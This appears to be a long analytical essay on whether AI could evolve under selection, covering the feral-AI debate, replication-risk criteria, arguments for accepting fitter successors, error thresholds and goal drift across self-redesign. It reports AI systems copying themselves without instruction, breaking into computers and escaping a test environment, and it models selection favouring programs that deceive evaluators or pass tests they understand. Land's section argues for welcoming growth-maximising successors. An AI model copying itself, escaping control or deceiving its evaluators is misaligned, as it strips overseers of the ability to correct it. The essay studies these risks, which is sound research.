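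In *Reply to Boudry*, published on 2 July, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that even breeding can go wrong, because breeders will have to judge increasingly complex systems by their behaviour. Tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. If a system fails disastrously once in a million uses, 10,000 tests have only about a 1% chance of catching it, yet a billion uses would produce about 1,000 disasters. In another newsletter essay, *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts that this is a risk, but points out again that breeders judged dogs by their behaviour for thousands of years. However, a faulty AI system, unlike a badly bred dog, could make a million copies of itself before anyone notices.

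They also disagree about deception. Boudry thinks language models produce deceptive text mostly because they imitate human writing, and that developers select against it when they train the next model. Müller and colleagues reply that deception gives AI systems leverage over people wherever it comes from, and that a system could use this leverage to gain the ability to replicate. In his second essay, Boudry argues that true deception has to benefit the deceiver, and that fooling people has no effect on a deployed model's future copies. This last claim seems too strong, because if people keep using systems that flatter them or exaggerate their own usefulness, companies will run more copies of those systems.

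How soon AI might become feral is harder to settle. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and others in which they broke into computers to make unauthorised copies. They accept that evolution did not produce these abilities, but say the abilities could lead to an ecosystem. Boudry still regards every current AI system as domesticated. One reader of his second essay disagreed, describing a recent incident in which OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Such an escape weakens the assumption that a system stays under control because its developer intended it to, although a single escape does not establish a lineage, because selection needs repeated copying and inherited differences.

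The two sides would also set different standards of proof. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle and say governments should plan for the worst outcomes that experts consider possible, which include the collapse of society. Boudry objects that the principle covers the harm a technology might do but not the harm of going without it. He blames such thinking for opposition to nuclear power, which prolonged air pollution from fossil fuels, and to Golden Rice, a genetically modified crop that could have prevented blindness. He still leaves room for a narrower rule against catastrophic and irreversible risks, which could well include feral AI.

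A smaller dispute concerned whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment". Boudry had objected that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that had long evolved in the wild, whereas people have bred AI throughout its history. According to the reply, the comparison was about regulation, since scientists had known how new animal diseases could reach humans and governments could have restricted those routes. Boudry doubts that anyone knew all those routes.

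### What computer worms show

Computer viruses and worms have copied themselves across networks since the 1980s, a history that a comment in Boudry's newsletter calls a "decades-long natural experiment". Boudry considers viruses the closest analogue to feral AI and finds their history fairly reassuring. New malware often gains a temporary advantage, but defenders update their software long before every computer is infected. Neither side has won permanently, and the contest has never produced a true catastrophe.

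In their 2025 paper, Boudry and Friederich list most computer viruses as marginal cases of natural selection, because the viruses copy themselves without any source of variation. This fits Farmer and Belin's observation that early viruses evolved mainly through their programmers. Some later viruses do alter their own code to avoid detection, but people still design most of the important improvements. The history of malware therefore shows that defenders can usually keep up with human attackers. It is much weaker evidence about whether they could keep up with software that finds new security holes and passes these discoveries on to its copies, although defenders would have AI systems of their own.

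Boudry accepts that feral AI would probably be very hard to eliminate, since every attempt would favour the versions that escaped. He expects a long arms race in which obedient AI systems hunt the feral ones, and notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. He mentions one exception, the large animals that prehistoric humans wiped out, but says feral AI would face intelligent opponents. The comparison with parasites works best while feral AI depends on people. A parasite that kills all its hosts dies with them, whereas an AI system that ran its own power stations and chip factories could survive without people.

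If feral software behaved like today's malware, it would not displace an incumbent. It might permanently occupy, say, 1% of all computers and force the incumbent to spend a few per cent of its income on security. To displace the incumbent, feral software would have to keep increasing its share, which no worm has done for long.

### Who controls reproduction

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, tried to turn the distinction between breeders and ecosystems into something that regulators could measure. Their letter, which PNAS published on 10 July, proposes checking every important AI system, together with the software around it, for five properties:

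- It can create new copies or instances of itself.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later versions.
- Something produces variation, such as rewriting, retraining or merging.
- Some pressure favours certain variants, whether from test scores, sales or the need to avoid deletion.
- It can act on the outside world, for example through a web browser or rented computers.

Rana and Singh would also require developers to keep records of each system's ancestry and to meet fixed conditions before release. No system could acquire cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision, and developers would have to show in advance that they could shut it down. Rana and Singh sum up the question as "Can this system become a lineage?" An agent that rewrites its own instructions and keeps the improvements already has inheritance, variation and selection. But it still lacks the first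 property on the list if only its operator can start new copies.

The two sides disagree less in practice than their titles suggest. Everyone in the exchange accepts that software can evolve and that blind selection among self-copying AI systems would be dangerous. Boudry endorses a ban on releasing such systems, the policy his opponents wanted most. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), he writes that "everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction". *Evolvable AI* distinguishes breeders from ecosystems on almost the same basis.

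The two views differ over what counts as control. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book*, a 2022 essay, holds that computers cannot succeed humans by evolution until they replicate without any human help. Hendrycks would answer, as Butler might have, that a machine can reproduce through people who feel they have no choice but to build it. In his view, a company that must copy the most competitive system or go bankrupt only appears to be in control.

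A more useful test is whether anyone could stop the copying. A company that runs a model only on its own computers can delete every copy, though it may lose money by doing so. Once the company publishes the model for anyone to download, it can no longer recall the copies, but thousands of people still decide whether to make more. A system that could rent computers and copy itself onto them could keep reproducing even after all of those people decided to stop.

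## The view that replacement by fitter successors is acceptable

Hendrycks and Boudry disagree about how likely AI systems are to escape human control, but both want to prevent it. Other writers think fitter successors could replace us and drop many of our values without this being a disaster. They include Hanson, the philosopher Nick Land and the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who hold this view for quite different reasons.

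### Hanson on changing values

Hanson starts from the historical record. Competition has shaped life on Earth for about four billion years, and creatures with brains for at least half a billion. He thinks those creatures' lives were on average worth living, as were the lives of the roughly hundred billion humans among them. Values also changed throughout human history. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, a record of his debate with the AI researcher Katja Grace, he mentions changes in people's values about gender, family, work and religion.

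Hanson expects such changes to continue and doesn't mind much. Our descendants might get so used to communicating by text that they stop talking aloud and mostly lose interest in music, though they would still have other arts. Hanson asks people who find this terrible to say exactly what they want to preserve. Hardly anyone wants to fix today's taste in songs or clothes forever, and selection would preserve the wish for descendants anyway. Alexander seems to want to preserve values somewhere between these two levels, and Hanson sees no clear reason to choose that point.

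Hanson extends this tolerance to AI. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, he argues that evolved creatures tend to be wary of rivals but indulgent towards descendants, even strange ones, and that AI systems are literally our descendants. In general Darwinian theory, a descendant is a later thing that resembles an earlier one because the earlier one helped cause it. DNA is one way this happens, but a novel that inspires similar novels also has descendants, as does a kicked pebble that knocks others in the same direction, though the pebble's lineage soon ends. Hanson thinks the descendants most worth helping are those that inherit many of our features, need our support, do little harm to our other descendants and are likely to spread widely. *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024) quotes his earlier claim that fighting one's descendants because they are strange is "a huge evolutionary mistake".

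Readers of Hanson's post objected that he gives no reason to care about descendants in this sense. People care about particular individuals and about experiences they share with other humans. A couple who decide not to have children may also be making an evolutionary mistake, but few people would say they had done anything wrong. Hanson's own list also counts against some AI successors, because future humans are our descendants too, and an AI system that drove them out would do them great harm.

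Fitness still matters to anyone who wants their values to last. In *On Evolved Values*, Hanson points out that a generous act can reduce the number of generous people later. If 1,000 people each build one bridge per generation, and the effort shrinks their numbers by 10% a generation, they and their successors will build about 10,000 bridges in all. If each built half as many and the group stayed the same size, it would reach that total in 20 generations and could then keep building. This is a good reason to pursue one's values in ways that don't reduce fitness, but not a reason to welcome successors who build no bridges.

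Hanson also argues that only stopping evolution, or slowing it to a crawl, could fix values permanently. That would take a strong government over the whole civilisation, and such a government might decay and would eventually meet aliens that had kept evolving. According to *robin hanson and i talk about ai risk*, he sees value drift as a separate problem from AI alignment, the task of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, because even well-aligned AI would speed up social change. Preventing that change could mean settling no other stars for a billion years. He doesn't think the present order is safe either. The Trajectory, a podcast about posthuman intelligence, reports his warning that our civilisation is losing its ability to adapt and will probably collapse and give way to one that adapts better.

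Hanson says he accepts "modest" value drift, but this is in some tension with his forecast that our descendants will simply want more descendants. He expects this under any government that leaves room for selection. In a democracy, for example, the lineages best at winning influence over the rules on who may reproduce would spread. Hanson calls the prediction disturbing. His evidence covers four billion years, but it comes from creatures that wanted many things, such as food, company and play, so it is weak evidence about creatures that want only descendants.

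### Land on growth for its own sake

Land, in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, welcomes replacement by fitter successors, which Hanson only accepts. He contrasts capitalism with a thermostat, which corrects any departure from a set temperature. In capitalism, commerce pays for industry and industry expands commerce, so each departure leads to a larger one. Land writes that the process "grows in order to grow" and that mankind is "its temporary host, not its master". He expects attempts to control it to come too late, because people have less time to decide as it speeds up.

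Many AI researchers accept the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent of any intelligence could have almost any final goal. Land rejects it, for reasons quoted in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, a 2017 blog post. Nearly every goal requires an agent to preserve itself, use resources efficiently, acquire more of them and be creative. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro described these as basic drives of advanced AI. Land claims that they are the only real purposes, because nature has never produced a final value except by exaggerating a useful one.

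*Of Machines and Monkeys* grants that love and justice may be evolutionary adaptations. But if nature sets no higher purpose, people are free to choose their own, such as loving their neighbours. Land's account of history also seems to count against his conclusion. If friendship began as a means of survival and people now value it for itself, then final values other than growth already exist.

Land also imagines Gandhi being offered a pill that would make him vastly more intelligent but might change his values in ways he cannot foresee. Gandhi could judge the new values properly only after taking it. Land thinks he should take it, because no other guide to action deserves more trust than intelligence, and he expects those who refuse such pills to lose to those who accept. But Gandhi could wait for a safer pill, or first study this pill's effects on other people. Even if those who refuse do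 lose, this shows only that their values are less competitive, not that they are mistaken.

Land's position is close to growth-maximisation, but he mostly praises the growth of intelligence. A defender could say that minds that keep getting smarter can keep discovering new things to value, whereas a universe full of paperclips is a dead end. This is reassuring only if those minds value something besides getting smarter.

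### Millidge on what competition has already produced

Millidge gives the most hopeful version in *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, from December 2025. He thinks any theory on which competition destroys everything we value must be wrong somewhere, because humans evolved under harsh competition. Affection and friendship give an animal allies when it is in trouble. Play and curiosity help it learn. Anger leads animals to punish cheats, and envy helps stop one member of a group from becoming too powerful. Ideals like honour, justice and liberal democracy extend cooperation to much larger groups. Millidge thinks spare resources mostly allow random drift, usually towards things we don't value, whereas Alexander counted them among the things that protect values from competition.

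A simple game shows how competition can reward cooperation. Two agents each earn 3 points a round by cooperating. Either can betray the other and earn 5 points once, but the victim then refuses to cooperate again, and both earn 1 point a round from then on. If there is always a 90% chance of another round, an agent that always cooperates can expect 30 points and a traitor only 14. If the chance is below 50%, betrayal earns more.

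Millidge lists six conditions under which competition tends to produce values like ours, and discusses how AI might change them.

| Condition | How AI might change it |
|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | One system might become stronger than all the others together |
| Gains from cooperation | Agents with a single goal each would have less to trade |
| Cheating that others can punish | Agents that read one another's code might make cheating impossible |
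| Memory and reputation | Agents could remember every past dealing |
| Good communication | Agents could pass on their internal states directly |
| Limited computing power | Agents could calculate each time whether betrayal would pay |

Several of these changes would make cooperation easier, but they might also make some human values unnecessary. Millidge regards "thou shalt not steal" as a rule of thumb for agents that can't work out every consequence. Agents that could do so might still cooperate, but without moral principles as we know them.

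In discussing equal power, Millidge distinguishes between being stronger than anyone else and being stronger than everyone else combined. An AI system with 30% of all power would be 30 times as strong as each of 70 rivals with 1%, yet together they could outmatch it by more than two to one. He thinks that if most AI systems were roughly aligned, they would have strong reasons to join forces against a paperclip-maker.

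AI systems might merge. Ancient empires stopped growing partly because rulers had to trust generals who might want the throne, whereas an AI system could send a copy of itself. Millidge accepts that merging could end in a singleton, but he expects its values to be less arbitrary than those of a system that seized power alone, because it would have to attract members by offering goals they could share. He compares this to the spread of liberalism, which allowed people with different beliefs to work together. However, minds with little to contribute would have less influence over the terms of a merger.

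### What a fully competitive world would contain

Carlsmith thinks a world of growth-maximisers would be less mindless than people imagine. Locusts and tumours compete poorly in the long run because they destroy what they live on and can't build spaceships. In ForeCast's *Consciousness and Competition*, an interview with Fin Moorhouse, Carlsmith expects the winners to have immense knowledge and extraordinary technology. Whether their world would contain anything else of value depends on which good things competence requires and which have only accompanied it so far.

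Carlsmith argues that machines could at least be conscious. He imagines a person whose brain turns out to be a computer made of gold. If engineers replaced its parts one by one with silver ones that did the same job, the person would notice nothing and keep reporting experiences, so Carlsmith concludes that the silver brain would be conscious too. He admits that nobody may be able to do this with a real brain, whose parts may depend on the exact properties of particular molecules. The example also changes only the material, whereas competition would change the program. Consciousness would survive that change if every mind that can model itself is conscious, which Carlsmith thinks possible. But if consciousness depends on the particular way human brains work, a more efficient design could lose it, as in Bostrom's economy of unconscious workers.

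Pleasure looks less secure. Growth-maximisers would have preferences, and some people think pleasure is closely tied to getting what one wants, but Carlsmith finds this harder to believe. An agent needs to tell better outcomes from worse ones, but it makes the same choice whether it rates two outcomes at +2 and +1 or at −1 and −2. If pleasure and pain work like these ratings, selection for competence would not determine whether life was mostly pleasant or mostly miserable, and a designer could make it pleasant at no competitive disadvantage. Satisfying preferences may not be enough either. Carlsmith imagines unconscious agents, one that wants staples and another that wants paperclips, trading to their mutual advantage in a well-functioning market that benefits nobody who can feel anything.

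Some people hope that whatever works well will also be beautiful, as a gazelle is. Carlsmith offers missiles and factories as counterexamples. Moorhouse suggests that a successful space programme would at least be intricate, with many specialised parts, rather than a uniform grey goo. Carlsmith thinks this might be better than endless paperclips, but finds little comfort in a universe of very detailed machines. Enjoying beauty is also different from producing it. Mathematicians often use elegance as a guide to which ideas will work, so a competent mind might keep something like a sense of beauty for its own field, but it would have no obvious need for sunsets or songs.

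Cooperation has the strongest case for being necessary, at least among agents that can help or harm one another. But in the game above, an agent strong enough to take 4 points a round by force could expect 40 points, compared with 30 from cooperating. Cooperating would earn it less however likely the agents were to meet again. This is the main objection to Millidge's view, and one comment on his talk supports it by citing how humans have treated other animals. Another comment there concedes that competition only sometimes produces goodness, and that the resulting cooperation might not include people.

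Cooperation may also lack what people value in friendship. A critic of the talk distinguishes caring about a friend for the friend's own sake from treating friends well for the benefits. People easily drop habits that are merely useful, as when a child stops asking their parents for lifts once this no longer helps. An agent that was friendly only for the benefits would stop just as easily. Millidge's point about readable minds suggests a reply. If agents could see one another's motives, they would prefer partners whose loyalty did not depend on personal gain, so real loyalty might be a competitive advantage. But this would still favour loyalty only towards valuable partners.

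Diversity would probably survive in some form. Plankton compete fiercely in a fairly uniform ocean, yet no single species has taken over. Millidge attributes this partly to limited energy, which prevents any organism from being good at everything, and partly to frequency-dependent selection. Under this kind of selection, a type's fitness falls as it becomes common because others specialise in exploiting it. Suppose a type grows 10% faster than its competitors when it is rare, but its lead shrinks by two percentage points for every tenth of the population it gains. The lead disappears when the type reaches 50% of the population, and it spreads no further. The earlier calculation, in which a rival with a constant 1% advantage took over completely, leaves this effect out. Carlsmith adds that competition often has no overall winner, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses on land. Distance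 also helps, because a message to the nearest star system and back takes more than eight years, which would give the parts of a civilisation spread between stars time to grow apart.

However, plankton differ in how they live, and the worry about growth-maximisers concerns their goals. Machines could be as varied in their methods as the species in a rainforest and still all pursue the same goal.

### When useful things and good things separate

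Carlsmith describes the general worry behind these cases, which is that two traits may go together in ordinary cases but separate in extreme ones. Simply picking the most powerful agent from a fixed population does limited damage. If power and kindness follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.8, the most powerful of a million agents should be about 4.9 standard deviations above average in power and about 3.9 above average in kindness.

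Repeated selection is harsher because it keeps producing new designs, and a correlation seen in earlier designs may not hold for them. Suppose agents gain trust by spending money on others, and the trust brings in more than they spend up to 4% of income but less beyond that. Selection would not push spending above 4%, even if everyone's welfare required 20%. It would not push spending down to zero either, so a trait that is useful up to a point would survive up to that point. An observer who saw only agents spending between 0% and 4% might miss the limit and conclude that competition rewards kindness, because the kindest agents in that population do best.

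Carlsmith uses a story about three fish to answer the argument from history. Each fish can create a bigger one, which will then eat it. The middle fish can be glad that the small fish created it and still refuse to create the big one. In the same way, people can value what evolution has produced without wanting evolution to continue on the same terms.

In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) summarises a related argument by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that knowing how evolution or training shaped a mind tells us little about what it will want in different circumstances. This is a reason to doubt that competition among AI systems will produce familiar values, since their circumstances will be very unlike those of our ancestors. The argument is less of a problem for Hanson's forecast about reproduction, which assumes that selection continues in the new circumstances.

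### Facts and values

Some of these disagreements are about facts. Better theories of consciousness could show whether efficient minds would have experiences. Time will show whether power stays spread among many AI systems, which Millidge's argument depends on, and whether a civilisation that limits competition decays, as Hanson fears. Experiments with evolving agents could give some evidence on whether final goals tend to turn into a bare desire for growth.

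Hanson and Carlsmith are closer on values than their conclusions suggest. Carlsmith doesn't want to preserve humanity as it is. He thinks our morality is incoherent, expects much of it to need replacing, and worries that limits on competition could lock in the status quo. He regrets the word "locust" because it labels some agents as pests before anyone has tried to bargain with them. But he wants change to come largely through learning and reflection, while Hanson thinks values have never changed mainly because of moral arguments.

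Grace's disagreement with Hanson is harder to settle with evidence. She thinks it would be bad if most of the long-term future went to value systems that produce nothing she considers good. Hanson replies that values have always changed, which is true, but Grace could accept this and still think the outcome bad. Someone who cares about descendants whatever their values, or who shares Land's enthusiasm for growing intelligence, would judge the same future differently.

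Moral realists, who believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks, might hope that very intelligent successors would discover those truths and act on them. Carlsmith doubts that intelligence would be enough. If being wrong about one small area of mathematics made an agent more powerful, strong enough selection would eventually produce brilliant mathematicians who were wrong about that area. Selection could also produce minds that knew what was good and didn't care. The realist's hope is more plausible if competition ends early, while the winners still have some motive to do good and time to think about what that involves.

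Selection may affect how many agents hold each of these views. If checking successors' goals slows growth, acceptance of replacement will spread through the population even if it is a mistake.

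## Whether goals survive repeated copying and redesign

The resources an agent needs to check its successors depend on whether it copies itself or designs something new. Engineers can make copying faults almost as rare as they like, but nobody knows how to make redesign equally reliable.

### Eigen's error threshold

In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how much information a self-copying molecule can pass on if it sometimes makes mistakes. In the simplest version, which Eigen's collaborator Schuster (2018) uses in *Molecular evolution between chemistry and biology*, every symbol has the same chance p of an error. A copy of L symbols then has no errors with probability

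Q = (1 − p)^L ≈ e^(−pL)

Suppose the original type leaves s copies for every one that its faulty relatives leave. Only a fraction Q of those copies are exact, so the original type survives only if sQ is greater than 1. (A later error occasionally reverses an earlier one, but this is rare enough to ignore.) Taking logarithms gives Eigen's error threshold:

L < ln(s) / p

If s is 2 and one symbol in a million is miscopied, the limit is about 693,000 symbols. If the symbols are bits, that is 87 kilobytes, which could hold a long essay but not a mind. With one error in 10¹⁵, the limit rises to about 7 × 10¹⁴ bits, or 87 terabytes, enough for more than forty AI models with a trillion parameters each, stored at 16 bits per parameter.

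Faulty copies are common even when the error rate is below the limit. The original type's share of the population settles at (sQ − 1) / (s − 1). For s = 2, that share is 90% when 95% of copies are exact, 20% when 60% are, and zero when 50% are. If copying is even less accurate, according to *Viral quasispecies*, the fittest sequence loses its dominance and the population drifts among the possible sequences.

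Below the threshold, selection can preserve the message in Eigen's molecules because faulty copies reproduce less. But if an incumbent spends 1% of its income on people and forests, a copy that loses this commitment grows faster. Then s is about 0.99 and ln(s) is negative, so selection cannot maintain a message of any length, and the incumbent has to prevent or catch the faults itself.

*Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) shows what can happen to a message that doesn't help its carrier reproduce. In this artificial-life experiment, tiny language models reproduce by writing out a program that trains the next model to write out the same program. One lineage also carried an abridged short story by Ambrose Bierce, which the models copied but didn't use. Selection favoured copying that was accurate and used few resources. After 300 steps the story had lost its title, several words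 had changed, and two deletions had cut it from 2,141 bytes to 1,282, so every later copy used fewer resources. Errors in the working code were usually fatal, so they did not spread.

### Correcting errors by vote

The simplest way to correct errors is to store a message three times and accept whatever at least two copies agree on. A bit then comes out wrong only if two or three of its copies are wrong, which has probability

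3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

If each copy of a bit has an error rate of 1 in 1,000, a majority vote among three copies gives the wrong result about 3 times in a million, and a vote among five about once in 100 million. The system can also replace any outvoted copy each time, so that errors don't build up. Over 1,000 rounds of copying, a single unprotected bit with the same error rate has a 63% chance of changing at least once. With a three-way vote and repair in every round, the chance is about 0.3%.

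Three-way voting makes random faults negligible for a well-run incumbent. Suppose a description of its goals takes up a million bits, each with a 1 in 10¹⁵ chance of being copied wrongly, and it makes a billion copies a day. Without voting, about one copy a day will contain an error. With voting, it could copy at that rate for a million years with only about a one-in-a-million chance of any error.

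However, the calculation assumes the errors are independent. If a bug in the copying software changes all three copies in the same way once in 10,000 times, the real error rate is at least 1 in 10,000, more than thirty times what the formula gives for the first example. An attacker who can reach one copy may also be able to reach the others.

The code that counts the votes needs protection too. In another of Hintze's experiments, the models inherited their parents' numerical weights with small random changes. Each model wrote out a program for copying itself and a table of 64 instructions for a simple game of catching falling blocks. Eight letters encoded each instruction, and its meaning depended on the majority of them. But the rest of the program, about 70% of the text, was unprotected. Harmful changes accumulated there, and at the highest mutation rate most populations died out.

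### What an exact copy leaves open

Accurate copying preserves the stored text of a goal, and can preserve a whole AI system if its file is small enough to store and check. But it doesn't determine how the system will apply the goal in circumstances its makers never considered. Suppose an incumbent sends exact copies of itself to two stars with instructions to look after people, and both later encounter uploaded minds. Although neither file contains a copying error, one copy decides that uploads are people after a century of working alongside machines, while the other decides that they are tools.

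MacAskill's proposal to preserve the original interpreter along with the text would help here, because both copies could ask the same AI the same question and get the same answer. That answer might still differ from what the founders would have wanted, because the AI's training might not have covered the question.

Stated goals can also stay the same while behaviour changes. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, let six language models repeatedly rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions that a model reads before each conversation. Across 54 experiments, the wording changed a good deal, but honesty, clarity and curiosity kept appearing among the values in the prompts, even in one run with more than 100 revisions. Two versions of Claude ended every run by declaring that they needed no more changes, while GPT-4o did so in only 11% of its runs.

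This is only weak evidence that values survive self-modification. As Stroganov acknowledges, the study measures the text of the prompts, and a model may not follow its prompt. The underlying models also never changed, and a model trained to talk about honesty would probably keep adding it to its instructions whatever the previous version contained. A harder test would change the model that writes the instructions.

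### Designing a successor

An agent with a goal usually has a reason to protect that goal from change, as *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) explains. But wanting a successor with the same goal doesn't ensure that the agent can build one. If the successor is more intelligent, its designer can't predict everything it will do, since a designer that could would already be as capable. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes theoretical work on how an agent might still justify trusting such a successor. Existing proofs that goals survive self-modification apply to idealised agents under particular conditions. The survey treats it as an open question whether similar guarantees can hold for real systems that revise themselves many times.

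For a goal to have a 99% chance of surviving 1,000 redesigns in a row, each redesign can have at most about a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing it. Testing can provide some of this reliability. If one redesign in 1,000 loses the goal and tests catch 99% of those failures, the remaining risk is 1 in 100,000 per redesign. But unlike a random copying fault, a successor with the wrong goal may understand the test and try to pass it.

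Voting is also less useful for redesign than for copying. Three copies of a file normally fail in different places, but three designers with the same training may all overlook the same problem. If they produce three different successors, there is no original to show which one is right.

Hintze also tested a method between copying and full redesign, in which a language model teaches a newly built one. He trained Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a small model with about 600 million parameters, to write out a program that would create its successor. The successor had the same structure but started with random weights and learned from text the parent wrote. After about a billion tokens (words or pieces of words), the successor reproduced the program almost exactly, but even after two billion it had recovered only about a third of its parent's advantage over random guessing on standard tests.

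The successor kept more of the facts its parent was most confident about, and it resembled its parent least on text unlike what the parent normally wrote. If goals behave like this, teaching may preserve an agent's everyday habits but lose what it would have done in rare situations, where a long-lived system most needs its goals to be reliable. However, the experiment measured knowledge rather than goals, and an agent trying to pass on its goals could choose better teaching material than random samples of its own writing.

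### A tree of possible programs

Harris's *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (April 2026) models evolution as movement through an infinite tree. Each point on the tree is a program, and its branches lead to the successors it might design, each with its own probability. No branch leads back to an earlier design, because a lineage is extremely unlikely to return to one. Even if every program had to fit into one terabyte, there would be about 10 to the power of 2.4 trillion possible programs.

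A program's fitness is again the computing power that people allocate to its descendants. People might allocate it based on scores in a computing task or on their own judgement after talking to the programs, but they do not choose what successors a program designs.

A program's immediate fitness is a poor predictor of its long-run success. Suppose program A triples in number now, but all its descendants multiply by 1.1 per generation. Program B just replaces itself now, but its descendants multiply by 1.2. B's lineage overtakes A's after 13 more generations, and after 50 it is about 26 times as large. Harris calls the long-run growth factor of a program's descendants its lineage exponent. It is the geometric mean over time of the average fitness of the program's living descendants in each generation.

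A child program's lineage exponent can be lower than its parent's but never higher, because the parent's exponent already includes the long-run success of all its descendants. If all the exponents settle to fixed values, any branch whose exponent is lower than the first program's will eventually make up a negligible share of the population, however well it does at first.

Fitness can still fall in this model, even when people choose which programs to support. The simplest case is a tree without side branches, where each program designs exactly one successor that is a little worse than itself. People then have no better program to choose, because the earlier designs are gone. An AI company could avoid this by keeping its old programs and running them again, but the basic model doesn't include that option.

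### Locking and why fitness converges

Harris therefore adds a condition called η-locking, which requires at least a fixed fraction η of the successors each program designs to be locked copies of it. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and can only make more locked copies. Harris proves that if fitness also has an upper limit, the population's average fitness converges to the highest value that reachable programs attain or approach. Locking preserves a particular program, so it differs from lock-in, which keeps a set of goals or institutions in control.

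To see why, suppose the highest reachable fitness is 2 and a tenth of every program's successors are locked copies. Some locked programs will have a fitness above a level slightly below the maximum, such as 1.9. If a reachable program has a fitness of 1.95, for example, its locked copies will be in this group and will multiply by 1.95 every generation.

Everything outside the locked group grows by a factor of at most 1.9 per generation. Programs with a fitness of 1.9 or less can't exceed that factor. An unlocked program with a higher fitness might multiply by as much as 2, but a tenth of its successors join the locked group, which leaves a factor of at most 1.8 outside it. The locked group therefore gains on everything else by a factor of at least 1.95/1.9 per generation, or about 13 every hundred generations, and eventually makes up nearly the whole population. The same argument works for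 1.99 or 1.999, so average fitness approaches 2.

Without locking, average fitness can keep rising and falling forever, even if a fixed fraction of each program's successors must be at least as fit as their parent. Locking prevents this because a locked copy's descendants can never fall below the fitness their lineage has already reached.

Locking also fails to secure the result if fitness has no upper limit. A new program may be so much fitter than all earlier ones that its first generation of descendants outnumbers all earlier locked copies. If a tenth of those descendants are locked copies and nearly all the others are useless, almost 90% of the population will be useless at that moment. This can happen again with each breakthrough. Harris proves that average fitness will sometimes exceed any given level, but does not know whether it can also keep returning to low levels.

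Programs can also be very fit without being useful to people. If usefulness varies smoothly with fitness and has a lower limit, the population's expected usefulness converges to the level typical of the fittest programs. But if a single bad program can cause a catastrophe, an average close to the maximum isn't enough. Among a billion programs, a faulty type that makes up one in a million still has 1,000 copies.

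### Selection for deception

Harris applies the theorem to a case in which the people allocating computing power can be fooled. Each program's fitness is the sum of two parts, one from real ability and one from deceiving its evaluators. A program passes on its ability and its deceptiveness independently. With locking and an upper limit on fitness, both parts rise to their highest reachable values.

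Suppose real ability can contribute up to 10 units of fitness and deception up to 3. A perfectly able and honest program scores 10, while an equally able but fully deceptive one scores 13. If honest programs start as 99% of the population, they become a minority after 18 generations. This can happen without anyone wanting deceptive programs, because the evaluators think they are rewarding ability.

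The result depends on deception giving programs an advantage. Boudry would probably object that developers select against deceptive systems when they notice them. If they caught such systems often enough to cancel the 3 extra units, the advantage would disappear. Deception might also take effort that a program could have put into its work, and then the two parts would not be independent. Harris suggests allocating computing power according to objective tests instead of human judgement. Programs might still find ways to score well without doing the intended task, but they would gain nothing by misleading people.

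### A locked incumbent

An incumbent that locks its design keeps its goals in every copy, because a locked copy can't drift. But its share of the population still depends on who else is competing, and locking preserves the fittest reachable design, whatever its goals are.

Suppose a locked incumbent has 99% of the population and a rival lineage has the other 1%. If the rival is fitter by a fraction a, the incumbent's share after t generations is

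share = 99 / (99 + (1 + a)^t)

| Generations | Incumbent's share if the rival is 1% fitter | If the rival is 5% fitter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 99% |
| 50 | 98% | 90% |
| 100 | 97% | 43% |
| 150 | 96% | 6% |
| 200 | 93% | 0.6% |

Every remaining copy of the incumbent still has its original goals at the end, but hardly any resources to pursue them. If the incumbent had been 5% fitter than the rival, the rival's share would have fallen from 1% to less than 0.01% in 100 generations. Locking works equally well whether the incumbent protects forests or maximises growth.

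The incumbent could unlock itself and redesign its copies to match the rival, but then it would again risk value drift. Checking the redesigned copies against a locked original, as in MacAskill's proposal, would reduce that risk.

Bostrom's remedy of controlling what counts as fit is more promising. If the incumbent allocated all the computing power, it could cancel the rival's advantage by cutting the rival's allocation by 4.8%.

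Harris acknowledges that the programs in his model don't communicate, form alliances or respond to what people and other programs do, and that they can't merge or borrow code from one another. These omissions both hurt and help an incumbent. It can't watch a rival grow and then intervene, or adopt the rival's better engineering, as real incumbents would try to do, but the rival can't deceive it, attack it or recruit its copies.

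A real population might lose its last unlocked program by chance. This can't happen in the model, which tracks fractions of a population that can shrink forever without reaching zero, so a few unlocked programs are always left to discover something better. Something similar to this loss happened in Hintze's experiment with inherited weights. In twelve populations, a mutation disabled the line of code that altered the weights, and programs that copied themselves exactly took over because none of their offspring had fatal mutations. They had stopped evolving well short of perfect play, although a perfect strategy existed. An incumbent could therefore survive with an inferior design if exact copying took over everywhere before anyone found a better one, but it would need to be sure that no unlocked rivals remained.

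### Measuring how goals change

For redesign, the most important measurements in Eigen's condition are Q, now the chance that a redesign keeps the goal, and s, the fitness of agents with the goal relative to agents that have lost it. If 99% of redesigns keep the goal and agents with it are 2% fitter, sQ is about 1.01, and the goal can persist in roughly half the population. This might happen if most failed redesigns also damaged the agent's abilities. If agents with the goal are instead 1% less fit, sQ is about 0.98, and their numbers fall by about 2% per generation relative to everyone else. That might happen if failed redesigns mainly removed commitments that had held the agent back. Nobody has measured Q or s for AI systems that pursue long-term goals and design their own successors.

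Some methods for measuring changes in model behaviour already exist. *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models* (Qiao, Ding and Fan, 2026) compared 32 models from six families by their answers to the same 10,000 prompts. Models from the same family gave similar answers, and the families have become more alike over time. Repeating this comparison for every generation would show how quickly behaviour changes, but not whether a change came from different goals or greater capability.

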